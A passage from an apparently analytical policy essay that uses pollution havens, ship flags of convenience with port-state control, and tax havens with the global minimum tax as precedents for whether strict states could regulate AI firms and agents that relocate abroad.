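The effect is real but small, and it covers only firms that already had assets abroad. These firms should find it easiest to shift more, though the study cannot show how many others would leave for the first time. The OECD also reports that firms did not bring assets back when energy prices at home fell. If AI firms behaved similarly, a state whose strict rules drove some of them out could not count on getting them back by relaxing those rules.

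Battery recycling is a much stronger case of relocation. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen found that after the United States tightened its air-quality standard for lead in 2009, airborne lead fell sharply near the affected American plants, most of which recycled batteries. Exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, and Mexican recycling plants increased production relative to comparable industries. The health of newborn babies worsened within two miles of those plants, compared with areas slightly farther away. Tanaka and colleagues note that there had been little earlier evidence of environmental regulation shifting pollution from rich to poor countries.

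Rules on a single step of production seem easier to escape than rules on what a company sells. The American standard for battery recycling applied to the air around a plant, so someone could send old batteries by lorry to be recycled elsewhere. Google could similarly choose where to scan books for Google Books.

Newer trade studies have found larger effects than older ones. Karlsson thought the newer studies used faulty statistical models, so he re-examined the question with data on 31 countries from 1990 to 2006. He found that strict environmental policy did reduce exports of polluting goods, but only in some manufacturing sectors. His paper has not been peer-reviewed. Export figures are also indirect evidence of relocation, because a country's exports fall when its factories lose business to foreign rivals, even if no factory moves.

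Studies may find weak effects partly because they measure them poorly. The usual explanation is that pollution control makes up a small fraction of a firm's costs, but Levinson and Taylor find this unsatisfying in *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*. They think stricter rules probably have some effect, and they note that some researchers have found larger effects in cleaner industries, where pollution control should matter least.

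The pollution studies are an imperfect guide to AI firms. A manufacturer that moved abroad could usually keep selling to its old customers, since few countries barred goods because of the pollution their production had caused. In the terms of the worked example, the chance of exclusion was close to zero, yet most factories stayed. This is a reason to doubt that AI firms will rush to leave when they do risk losing customers. But a smelter is far harder to move than a program. A growth cap could also cost an AI firm much more than a chimney filter costs a factory, so the studies are useful evidence about modest compliance costs but very weak evidence about caps.

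### What AI companies threatened and what they did

A company loses almost nothing by saying in a survey or to a legislature that a new rule will drive it abroad, and it may persuade the government to drop the rule. Such claims are therefore poor evidence of where companies will go, though they are good evidence of what companies want.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. Apple and Meta held back or delayed some of their AI products in the EU, though Lancieri and colleagues report that many people have suggested either company could leave altogether.

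A 2024 California bill would have imposed safeguards on the development of AI models in the state. Technology companies argued that it would harm America in the race to innovate and, according to Lancieri and colleagues, successfully pressed the governor to veto it. Because of the veto, nobody learned whether any developer would have left. Governments are most likely to give in to the threats they find most credible, so the threats they do test may be the ones companies were less likely to carry out. A record of companies that threatened to leave and stayed could therefore make the industry look less willing to move than it is.

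Google and Meta left China because they would not accept some of its government's requirements, including censorship, and OpenAI temporarily withdrew from Italy. All three gave up customers in one country and kept their headquarters where they were. None of them did what the argument about AI agents predicts, which is to move to a haven and keep selling to the market they left.

### Moving towards stricter law

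The worked examples count strict law only as a cost, but a firm may also pay for predictable law. Suppose a lenient government has a one-in-five chance each year of issuing an order that wipes out the firm's 10 million profit. The expected loss is 2 million a year, equal to the compliance cost in the example. A stricter country that would never issue such an order could be just as attractive, and a risk-averse firm would prefer it.

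Austria made roughly this case in June 2026. The US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*). Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to the European Commission proposing that the EU explore hosting the company. He offered "legal certainty, market access, capital" and compatible values. He argued that Anthropic "would not be constrained in Europe; it would be set free", according to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*.

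A year earlier, Lancieri and colleagues had thought companies might instead shift operations to the United States in search of lighter rules, because an executive order of January 2025 had rescinded several American safety measures. The order did make American law lighter, but Pröll's point was that it had not made American policy easier to predict.

Pröll's letter was only an offer. It did not explain how a move would work, and he conceded that people would doubt it was possible, according to Telegraph India's *Austria calls on European Union to host Anthropic amid US restrictions*. The Decoder called the idea unrealistic, partly because it considers Anthropic deeply patriotic and partly because the Trump administration might retaliate. But it thought Europe has a little leverage because American laboratories need European revenue.

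Toma (2026) raises a more basic objection in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, an opinion piece by a business consultant. A company that moved its staff and legal headquarters to Europe would still rely on American chips and cloud providers, so Washington could keep pressuring it. The firm in the worked example could escape the strict states' growth cap only if it kept its compute, and a laboratory fleeing an unpredictable government would need to do the same.

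Washington lifted the restrictions within weeks. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that an Anthropic employee told a European Parliament hearing on 14 July that the company would continue to cooperate with the US government on a lasting framework. The episode is a weak test of whether predictable law can attract an AI lab, because the company had no concrete proposal to accept and its main reason for accepting one soon disappeared.

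Britain had tried something more modest in the spring, after the US defence department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude chatbot for surveillance in the United States or for autonomous weapons. British officials drew up proposals for a larger London office and a dual listing, which lets a company's shares trade on stock exchanges in two countries, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. London's mayor also invited the company to move to the city, promising a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment". Anthropic already had around 200 employees in Britain.

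By June, Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding in London, where American AI companies were taking record amounts of office space (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*). The new offices were in addition to the companies' American operations. They also put more staff and property within the British government's reach, which a firm trying to escape regulation would want to avoid.

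## Flags of convenience: how ships escaped rules and how ports answered

The argument's third premise is that strict states cannot regulate actors that move abroad. Shipowners have tested this for about a century by registering their ships in countries with lighter rules. The premise looked true for most of that time, but it has looked weaker since 1982, when European governments agreed to inspect foreign ships systematically in their ports.

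### How a ship gets its nationality

According to *Shipping fleet statistics* (2026), a British government release, every merchant ship must have a country of registration, known as its flag state. On the high seas, the flag state has almost exclusive authority over the ship. It sets the rules on safety equipment, crewing and pollution, and it is supposed to inspect the ship and punish violations. Treaties have reversed the result of the *Lotus* case for collisions on the high seas, so only the flag state or the accused sailor's own country may prosecute.

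The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships. It requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship but doesn't define the term. The owner can be a foreigner, the crew can come from anywhere, and the ship never has to visit the country. A 1986 treaty would have required flag states' nationals to take part in owning or crewing their ships, but it didn't take effect because too few governments ratified it.

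After Guinea arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, it argued that the ship's link to that country was too weak for Guinea to have to recognise its nationality. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this in 1999, holding that the requirement for a genuine link exists to make flag states carry out their duties, not to give other states grounds for challenging a registration. A government that thinks a flag state has lost control of a ship can report the facts, and the flag state must then investigate. A ship's registration therefore gets much the same deference as a company's incorporation does under the internal affairs doctrine.

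### What an open registry sells

An open registry accepts foreign-owned ships, requires little or no connection to the country, and offers owners some benefit in return for their fees. *Flag state performance*, a paper by the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), lists the attractions as lower costs, looser crewing requirements and less vigorous regulation. The federation is not neutral, having campaigned against "flags of convenience" since 1948, but shipowners would probably give a similar list in milder terms. Some registries also offer secrecy, and the OECD has warned that they can provide cover for illicit activity.

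A shipowner can change a ship's flag without moving anything else. Llinás Negret (2016) points out in *Pretending to be Liberian and Panamanian* that Carnival Cruise Lines ran the world's largest cruise fleet from a suburb of Miami, and that 23 of its 24 ships had American home ports. But the ships flew foreign flags. This is a nearly pure case of regulatory arbitrage, because Carnival kept its headquarters and customers and changed only the law that applied on board.

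Owners can also use registration to limit what they owe after an accident. Vuillemey finds in *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* that shipping firms have increasingly separated legal from ultimate ownership and put each ship into its own subsidiary. If such a ship spills oil, the victims may end up suing a company whose only asset is the wreck.

American owners began moving ships to Panama's registry around 1920, and during Prohibition some passenger lines did so to serve alcohol. Liberia opened its registry in 1948 with the help of Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state. Companies based in Virginia now run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries.

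These three registries are the largest in the world. At the start of 2026, Liberia had 447 million deadweight tons (a measure of how much ships can carry), Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body. Those are roughly 18, 14 and 13 per cent of the world total of about 2.5 billion. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) put the shares a year earlier at 17.4, 15.2 and 12.5 per cent, so Panama's share has fallen.

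Estimates of how much of the world fleet uses open registries vary, probably because people disagree about which registries are open. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* reports that the ten largest hold 55 per cent of tonnage. Lloyd's List's *Why governments are turning up the heat on flag states* puts the total at around three-quarters of the fleet. Either way, most owners who could choose a lighter flag did so, whereas most factories in the pollution studies stayed where they were. The difference is probably because re-registering a ship costs so little.

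### Inspection in port

A country can board any ship in its ports, whatever flag the ship flies, because the ship is inside its territory. For a long time governments rarely did. According to a US Coast Guard history (1995), port authorities regarded interfering with another state's property as a very serious matter and detained foreign ships only in obvious cases.

Attitudes changed after the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany in March 1978 and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, or Paris MoU. It now has 27 active members, including Canada. Russia's membership has been suspended since 2022.

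The members enforce international conventions on safety, pollution and seafarers' working conditions, not rules of their own. They give no better treatment to ships from countries that never ratified the conventions, so an owner can't avoid the conventions by registering a ship in one of those countries.

1. Targeting. A shared database gives each ship a risk profile, which reflects its age, type, inspection history, management company, flag and the private body that certified it. A high-risk ship is due for inspection about every six months, a low-risk one every two or three years.
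2. Inspection. Officers board the ship, check its certificates and look at its general condition. They examine it more closely if something seems wrong. They carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found deficiencies in 9,879 of them, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Faulty fire doors were among the most common.
3. Detention. If the ship is unfit to sail, the port holds it until the owner has dealt with the problem. The owner earns nothing from it in the meantime. Officers detained ships in 688 cases in 2025, or 4.18 per cent of inspections.
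4. Banning. Members can refuse entry to a ship that officers have detained repeatedly, that sails off in defiance of a detention, or that fails to go to an agreed repair yard. They banned 19 ships in 2025, up from 15 the year before.

A ban applies at every port in the region. If each country had acted alone, a banned ship could have unloaded in the next country along the coast, and the strict port would mainly have lost trade.

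### Ranking the flags

The Paris MoU also publishes a ranking of flag states, which lets ports put pressure on registries over which they have no legal authority. It counts inspections and detentions over three years for every flag with at least 30 inspections, and sets two limits:

upper limit = *Np* + 0.5 + *z*√(*Np*(1 − *p*))

lower limit = *Np* − 0.5 − *z*√(*Np*(1 − *p*))

Here *N* is the number of inspections, *p* is the detention rate the members will tolerate, fixed at 7 per cent, and *z* is 1.645, the value for 95 per cent confidence. A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the Black List, one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the White List, and those in between go on the Grey List. The margin around 7 per cent keeps a small registry from being blacklisted because of a few chance detentions.

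Panamanian ships, for example, had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025. Seven per cent of that is about 401, and the formula puts the limits at 369 and 433. Officers detained Panamanian ships 338 times, which is below the lower limit of 369, so Panama is on the White List.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
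| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 245 | 19 | 7.8% | Grey |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The lists have 40 White flags, 19 Grey and 10 Black. The White List is not very exclusive. Liberia and Panama are both on it despite above-average detention rates in 2025, because the 7 per cent yardstick is well above the average. Inspectors also chose ships partly for risk, so the detention rates overstate the share of the whole fleet that is unfit to sail.

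The ranking affects owners because ports use it to decide which ships to inspect. A ship can count as low-risk only if its flag is on the White List and has been audited by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Owners who use a poorly ranked flag therefore lose time in port, which gives them a reason to leave a registry that slips down the ranking.

### Did standards fall?

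*Flagging Standards*, by the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre, finds that competition between ship registries did not keep driving standards down. Governments, international organisations and private groups excluded low-standard ships from ports and markets, which offset much of what an owner saved by using a lax flag. Open registries came under pressure to raise their standards, while traditional maritime states lowered theirs somewhat by creating second registries with lighter terms to win owners back, as Norway and Denmark did. The standards of the two groups converged above the lowest level.

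In the late 1990s the members of the Atlantic tuna commission banned imports of bluefin tuna from Panama, Belize and Honduras, whose vessels had been ignoring its catch rules. They lifted the ban on Panama after it brought its fleet under better control.

Panama's recent history with the Paris MoU also fits DeSombre's account. According to The Maritime Executive's *Big Three*, Panama returned to the White List by screening new registrations more strictly, improving its own inspections and checking high-risk ships before they reached Paris MoU ports. It lost about 5 per cent of its tonnage in the process. Panama gave up customers to satisfy foreign inspectors, so it was not simply racing to the bottom. But checking ships on their way to Europe could improve its score without doing much for its ships elsewhere.

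Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. The five largest open registries each have at most one bad mark out of 19 in the International Chamber of Shipping's table, described in MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). The Chamber is a trade association whose members use those registries. The organization running a similar inspection system for Asia and the Pacific partly credits its own work for a fall in accidents, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. This claim relies on a correlation between detentions and casualty rates, and newer ships or better navigation equipment could also have made shipping safer.

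Standards can also slip again. The Paris detention rate was about 3 per cent just before the pandemic and has been near or above 4 per cent since 2022. The Paris MoU looked for a particular kind of fault that would explain the increase and didn't find one.

If ports raised standards by excluding ships, standards should have stayed low wherever ports have no hold over the owner. Scrapping is a good test because a ship on its way to be scrapped will never need a European port again. The EU's ship recycling rules apply only to ships that fly a member state's flag, and they require those ships to use approved yards, none of which are in South Asia. Yet Bangladesh and India scrapped over 77 per cent of the tonnage sold for breaking in 2024, according to UNCTAD. An owner who wants to use a yard there can change the ship's flag first. Vuillemey finds that firms do use such "last-voyage flags" to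 avoid their end-of-life responsibilities.

### Surveyors and insurers

Few flag states have enough surveyors to examine ships all over the world, so most delegate the work to classification societies. These are private organisations that set technical standards for ships and certify that ships meet them. The owner chooses and pays the society, so a society can attract business by being lax.

The Paris MoU therefore ranks the societies as well. From 2023 to 2025 its officers held DNV, a large Norwegian society, responsible for 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections. They held minor societies, grouped as "Other", responsible for 35 detentions in only 342 inspections, about 70 times the rate. An owner can still shop for a lenient surveyor, but doing so raises the ship's risk profile and leads to more inspections.

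Insurers can also keep a badly maintained ship out of most ordinary trade by refusing to cover it. Shipowners insure their liability for oil spills, injuries and lost cargo through mutual associations called P&I clubs, twelve of which insure about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. A large oil tanker must carry proof of spill insurance to enter most countries' ports.

Clubs haven't always been strict, partly because they don't know enough about the ships. In *Tightening the screw on substandard shipping*, Coghlin explains how hard it is to identify the remaining bad operators. He wants marine insurers to share information more freely, even if governments have to change competition law to allow it. An owner rejected by one insurer may find another that doesn't know why.

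### The shadow fleet

All these pressures work only if the owner needs the strict states' ports or insurers. Owners in the "shadow fleet", which consists mainly of older tankers carrying oil in breach of sanctions, have largely stopped needing either. UNCTAD describes ships with poor maintenance, unclear ownership and no insurance, some of which nobody has inspected recently.

The fleet grew quickly after December 2022, when the G7 countries and the EU barred their shipping and insurance firms from handling Russian oil sold above a set price. Refiners in India and China kept buying it, and Russian insurers offered cover. A tanker could now load in Russia, sail past Europe and unload in Asia without entering a Paris MoU port. The Paris MoU warns that such ships pass through its members' coastal waters outside its inspection system. If one runs aground there, the coastal state may have to pay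 for the cleanup.

Governments responded by sanctioning individual ships. By May 2025 new EU, British and American sanctions covered about 3 per cent of the world's gross tonnage. The EU had listed nearly 600 ships by the end of that year. Reputable registries tend to strike off a sanctioned ship, but its owner can register it elsewhere. The average time it took to re-register fell by half in 2025.

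Some owners don't register their ships at all. A ship under a false flag claims the nationality of a country that never registered it. *IMO identifies 529 vessels flying false flags as registry fraud surges*, an undated post by the ship-tracking company AIS Vessel Tracker, reports that the IMO has identified 529 such ships. That is under 1 per cent of the world's larger ships, but their insurance papers may also be fake.

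Flying a false flag is a risk for the owner, because a ship without a nationality loses the protection of a flag state. The law of the sea lets any country's warships board a ship they reasonably suspect of being stateless. French forces boarded the tanker *Boracay* off France's Atlantic coast in September 2025, but it was sailing again within about a week. In December the United States seized the *Skipper* near Venezuela, and Guyana confirmed that the ship had been falsely flying the Guyanese flag. Another tanker, the *Bella 1*, fled from the US Coast Guard and registered in Russia during the chase, but American forces seized it in January 2026.

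Seizure works, but it takes warships and risks a confrontation with the country whose oil is on board, so few governments could do it to hundreds of tankers. In April 2026 the IMO's legal committee took a gentler approach, approving the first international guidelines on ship registration, as CNSS's *Cracking Down on Maritime Fraud and Flag Abuse!* (2026) reports. Under the guidelines, registries should check applicants more carefully. But UNCTAD had described the planned guidelines as non-mandatory, and checks on applicants don't catch owners who forge a registration without applying.

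Excluding these tankers from the ordinary market no longer raises their standards. Owners have a reason to repair a ship if repairs would let it return, but when a ship has been shut out for carrying sanctioned oil, fixing its safety defects won't get it back in.

### What an AI agent has to call at

Nussbaum's inference from ships to software assumes that shipowners escaped regulation and that easy tracking would have stopped them. Shipowners did escape their home countries' rules on registration, but governments then regained a good deal of control over safety through port inspections. Tracking matters less than Nussbaum suggests, and having a means of enforcement matters more. Governments can name every tanker on their sanctions lists, yet many of those tankers still deliver their oil.

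An AI agent needs customers, a way of collecting money, and chips in a data centre, and these are its nearest equivalent to a port. An agent is in one respect easier to stop than a ship, because it stops working as soon as its chips do, whereas a tanker can spend weeks at sea between ports. But an agent's data centre can be in a different country from its customers, while a ship that sells oil to Rotterdam has to go there.

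A port also has the whole ship physically present and can detain it until the owner makes repairs. A strict state that blocks a foreign AI service only keeps it out, and the agent continues to operate elsewhere. An official also could not inspect the agent the way a port officer tests a fire door, because the model runs on machines abroad and its operator could show the inspector one version and sell another. Port officers can also check a ship against detailed conventions accepted by most of the world's maritime states. No comparable treaty sets out what makes an AI agent safe or how much capital it should have.

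Bans would also be harder to enforce against AI agents than against ships. Every large merchant ship has an IMO number that stays with the hull for life, so a ban still applies after the owner changes the ship's name and flag. Software has no hull to attach a number to, so the owner of a banned agent could close it and start a copy under a new company with a clean record. The registry of credentials that Arbel and colleagues propose would help if banks and customers insisted on it, because a ban could then follow the human owners from one company to the next.

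Governments were also slow to use the power they had over ships. About sixty years passed between the first American transfers to Panama and the Paris MoU, and European authorities came together only after a disastrous oil spill. The delay was tolerable, in a sense, because although tankers had grown, a badly run ship in 1980 was otherwise not much more dangerous than one in 1920. Governments would have much less time to respond to an AI-run firm that had escaped a growth cap.

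## Tax havens and offshore finance

Port inspections work because ships have to come into port. Tax havens are a harder test of whether strict states can enforce their rules on those who move elsewhere, because profits and bank deposits don't have to pass through a place where they can be inspected. Tax havens are also a closer precedent for an AI-run firm, whose most valuable property may be software.

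### Booking profits and hiding wealth

Companies use havens mostly to book profits. Suppose a software company makes a profit of 100 million a year in a country that taxes profits at 25 per cent, so it owes 25 million. It sets up a subsidiary in a haven with a 5 per cent rate, transfers the rights to its software to the subsidiary, and pays a royalty of 80 million a year to keep using it. The royalty is deductible, so the company now has 20 million of profit at home and owes 5 million there. The haven collects 4 million on the royalty. The total tax bill has fallen from 25 million to 9 million, although the programmers, servers and customers have not moved.

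The arm's-length principle in tax law is meant to limit profit shifting by requiring companies in the same group to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. It works for copper, which has a market price, but works badly for the rights to a program that nobody else has bought. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) lists algorithms, along with trademarks and patents, among the assets that multinationals move to havens. Groups can also shift profits by mispricing the goods their subsidiaries sell one another, or by having a haven subsidiary lend to the rest at high interest.

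Individuals more often use havens to hide wealth. Someone deposits money in a foreign bank, perhaps in the name of a shell company, and leaves the income off their tax return. This is illegal in most countries and works only while the tax authority doesn't know about the account, so better information can expose it. The software company's royalty may be lawful and already appears in its accounts, so a government that wants to tax it needs a different tax rule.

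### The Eurodollar market

Large states have sometimes let offshore business grow because it served them. One example is the market in Eurodollars, which are dollars deposited in banks outside the United States and have nothing to do with the euro. In the 1950s, American rules capped the interest banks could pay on deposits and required them to hold reserves. Banks in London faced neither rule on dollar deposits, so they could offer better rates.

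Britain tightly controlled the use of its own currency, but the Bank of England let banks deal in dollars with foreigners because this brought business to London without putting pressure on the pound. The United States also gained, because American banks opened London branches to join the market and foreigners had another reason to hold dollars.

The United States could have done much more to stop the offshore dollar market. It supervised the American banks whose foreign branches took the deposits, and banks settled most dollar payments through accounts in New York. In 1969 the Federal Reserve required American banks to hold reserves against money they borrowed from their foreign branches, but it left the market open. A decade later it sought joint reserve requirements with other central banks, which did not agree. In 1981 it adopted the offshore approach at home by letting banks take foreigners'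 deposits, free of the reserve and interest rules, through special units called international banking facilities.

For much of the period, governments chose not to control offshore banking, so the size of the Eurodollar market is poor evidence that they could not have controlled it if they had thought it dangerous.

### How much profit companies shift

Tørsløv and colleagues estimated that multinationals shifted 36 per cent of their foreign profits to havens in 2015, or $616 billion out of $1.7 trillion. Foreign profits here are those booked outside the country where the multinational has its headquarters.

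The method compares foreign-owned firms in a haven with local firms in the same haven. In Ireland, foreign-owned firms booked about $8 of profit for every dollar they paid in wages, while local firms made about 50 cents. In high-tax countries, foreign-owned firms were slightly less profitable than local ones. The estimate assumes that without profit shifting the two ratios in a haven would be equal, so

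shifted profit = foreign firms' wages × (foreign profit-to-wage ratio − local profit-to-wage ratio).

If foreign firms in a haven paid $10 billion in wages and booked $80 billion in profit, while local firms earned 50 cents of profit per dollar of wages, the foreign firms' expected profit would be $5 billion. The other $75 billion would count as shifted under this method.

Foreign firms might be more profitable for ordinary reasons, such as having more machinery or doing more research. Tørsløv and colleagues found that differences in capital could explain at most a tenth of the gap. Research didn't explain much either, since only 8 per cent of the research staff at American multinationals' foreign subsidiaries worked in havens in 2014. When they varied all their assumptions together, their estimate of shifted profits ranged from $369 billion to $740 billion. A separate calculation, based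 on unusually large payments of royalties, fees and interest into havens, gave $646 billion. The rough size of the problem therefore seems fairly secure, though the 36 per cent figure is less certain.

The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objected to an early version of the study that put the share at 40 per cent. *"Missing Profits of Nations" Mistakes Tax Competition for Tax Evasion* argues that the study confuses ordinary competition between developed countries with evasion, as if a rich New Yorker who moved to Florida were hiding income in the Cayman Islands. The distinction matters because much profit shifting is legal and the list of havens includes countries with large real economies, such as the Netherlands and Switzerland. But the New Yorker actually moves, while the study is meant to measure profits that moved without the workers and equipment that would normally produce them.

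Some data may also count the same profit twice, when one subsidiary earns it and another receives it as a dividend. Tørsløv and colleagues reply that the statistics they use leave such dividends out. The problem is more serious for country-by-country reports, in which large multinationals report their profits, taxes and staff numbers in each country to tax authorities. *Profit Shifting of Multinational Corporations Worldwide* (2022) used these reports to estimate that companies shifted over $850 billion in profits in 2017. Tax Justice Network's *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world* (2026) explains that dividends inflated the profits in early reports, and it corrects for them in the 2016 to 2019 data. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that coordinates tax rules, clarified that companies should exclude such dividends, so later reports should be more reliable.

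Reports on individual companies give more detail, but they don't cover every company. *Global Profit Shifting of Multinational Companies* (Fuest, Greil and colleagues, 2025) studies more than 3,600 multinationals. These companies account for only about a quarter of the global tax revenue loss it estimates, and the rest is an extrapolation to other large firms.

*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* (Gidron, Wier and Zucman, 2026), the newest estimate, applies the profit-to-wage method to later years and finds that companies shifted $1,038 billion in 2023, or 34 per cent of foreign profits. The amount had grown by 69 per cent since 2015, but the share had fallen by two percentage points because total foreign profits grew faster. Governments lost the equivalent of 7.6 per cent of the corporate tax they collected worldwide.

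The share had been rising since 1975, when it was about 4 per cent, although the figures before 2015 rely on extra assumptions. If it had kept rising at the old rate, it would have passed 40 per cent by 2023. Gidron and colleagues think efforts to stop profit shifting had some effect, but they stress that the change in trend does not prove it.

American companies account for the whole decline in profit shifting. The share of foreign profits that they shifted fell from more than half in 2018 to 41 per cent in 2023, while the share for other companies rose from 27 to 31 per cent. The United States had just changed its tax law. Before 2018, according to Armitage and Perez (2026) in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, an American multinational faced a 35 per cent rate on profits at home and could pay nothing on profits abroad. It now faces 21 per cent at home and generally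 at least 14 per cent abroad. The change cut the tax saving from moving a dollar of profit offshore from 35 cents to about 7, and no haven had to change its law.

### Breaking bank secrecy

For most of the twentieth century, a government that suspected someone of hiding money abroad had to ask the tax haven about that person. It needed a name and some evidence to make the request, but bank secrecy kept that information from it.

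The US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 reversed this. It requires banks worldwide to find their American customers and report their accounts to the US tax authority. If a bank refuses, whoever pays it interest or dividends from the United States must withhold 30 per cent. A bank that received $200 million a year in such payments would lose $60 million, probably far more than it earned from a few secretive American clients.

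The United States enforced FATCA through banks' holdings of American securities, which few large banks could do without. Some countries' secrecy laws still prohibited their banks from reporting, so more than 100 governments made agreements with the United States that removed the conflict, many by letting banks report to their own tax authority first. The United States did not have to take the harsher step of closing any bank's dollar accounts.

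Other countries wanted the same information, and in 2014 governments announced the Common Reporting Standard, which requires banks to identify foreign account holders and report them each year to the local tax authority. That authority automatically sends the information to the country where the account holder lives for tax purposes. More than 100 jurisdictions, including many former secrecy havens, have signed such agreements.

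The *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* from the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, estimates that automatic exchange of bank information between countries has reduced offshore tax evasion by a factor of about three in ten years. Nobody can directly count money that people hide successfully, but other evidence supports the estimate. Parrinello's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* describes Danish research which found that automatic exchange may have closed up to 70 per cent of Denmark's offshore tax gap.

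*Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) finds that households' offshore wealth has stayed roughly constant relative to world output since 2001. If evasion fell while offshore wealth did not, many people must have kept their accounts abroad and started declaring them, which helps tax authorities nearly as much as bringing the money home would.

The system still has large gaps. Boas, Collin and colleagues compared reports with estimates of offshore wealth in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy*. Where they could make the comparison, the reports covered between 38 and 93 per cent of that wealth. Collin found, from accounts leaked from a bank on the Isle of Man, that the rules excused the bank from reporting 81 per cent of the wealth belonging to residents of participating countries. Responsibility passed to smaller entities, which had weaker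 reasons to comply.

The United States never joined the Common Reporting Standard. It receives information under FATCA but sends less back, and Faye and colleagues find that its share of the world's offshore wealth has risen. It has also exempted domestic companies from naming their owners, and in both cases it has been stricter about secrecy abroad than at home.

### A tax that other states can collect

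Automatic exchange did little about royalties, which tax authorities could already see. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories therefore agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals. It covers groups with annual revenue of at least 750 million euros and tests their tax rate separately in each country where they operate. If the rate in some country is below 15 per cent, the group owes a top-up:

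top-up = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − allowance for staff and physical assets).

Suppose the software company from the earlier example belongs to a group large enough to be covered. It has 80 million of profit in the haven and pays 5 per cent tax there. If its few employees and computers there entitle it to an allowance of 2 million, the top-up is 10 per cent of the remaining 78 million, or 7.8 million.

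| | No royalty | Royalty | Royalty with minimum tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit at home (millions) | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Profit in the haven | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Home tax at 25% | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Haven tax at 5% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Top-up | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Total tax | 25 | 9 | 16.8 |

The minimum tax cuts what the company saves through the royalty from 16 million a year to 8.2 million. The company still gains from shifting profits because the minimum rate of 15 per cent is below 25 per cent.

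Three kinds of state can collect the 7.8 million, in a fixed order.

1. The haven itself. It may charge a domestic top-up tax and keep the money.
2. The parent company's state. If the haven does nothing, this state collects the top-up from the parent under what the rules call the income inclusion rule.
3. Other states where the group operates. If neither of the others acts, these states collect it through the group's local companies under the undertaxed profits rule, which serves as a backstop.

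States that apply the backstop divide the money among themselves, half according to where the group's employees are and half according to where its physical assets are. Suppose only France and Belgium apply it, and France has three-quarters of the group's employees in the two countries and half of the assets. France's share is then 62.5 per cent, so it collects about 4.9 million and Belgium 2.9 million.

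The haven doesn't have to agree to any of this. It can keep its 5 per cent rate, but it cannot stop France from taxing a French company. The rules do rest on some prior consent, because the governments negotiating them through the OECD agreed to a "common approach". Under this approach, no member has to adopt the top-up tax, but each accepts that others may apply it (OECD, *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy*, 2026).

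Once enough other states have the minimum tax, a haven gains little by refusing it. The group will owe the 7.8 million to some government, so the haven may as well collect it. This gives havens, which spent decades competing to offer lower rates, a reason to stop at 15 per cent. Liechtenstein introduced the tax at the start of 2024. More than 60 countries had done so by August 2026, according to GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

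The revenue threshold exempts most companies but a much smaller share of shifted profits. *The Distribution of Profit Shifting* (Clifford, Miethe and Semelet, 2025) finds that the tax captures 95 per cent of the profits that German multinationals shift, because most shifting takes place in very large groups. There is not yet good evidence on how those groups have responded, because the first countries began to apply the tax in 2024 and the newest global estimate stops in 2023.

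### The American exemption

The United States withdrew its support for the minimum tax in early 2025. Congress then advanced a retaliatory tax aimed at countries that applied the rules to American companies, but removed it around the time of a June deal with the other G7 members (PwC, 2026). The deal was to exempt groups with an American parent. In January 2026, the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the OECD negotiations accepted this exemption as part of the "side-by-side package".

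An American group can now elect to owe nothing under either the parent-state rule or the backstop, but it still owes domestic top-ups in countries that charge them. If the software company had an American parent and the haven charged its own top-up, the group would pay the same 7.8 million as before. If the haven didn't, France and Belgium could no longer collect the money, and only American tax on foreign profits could raise the group's rate above 5 per cent.

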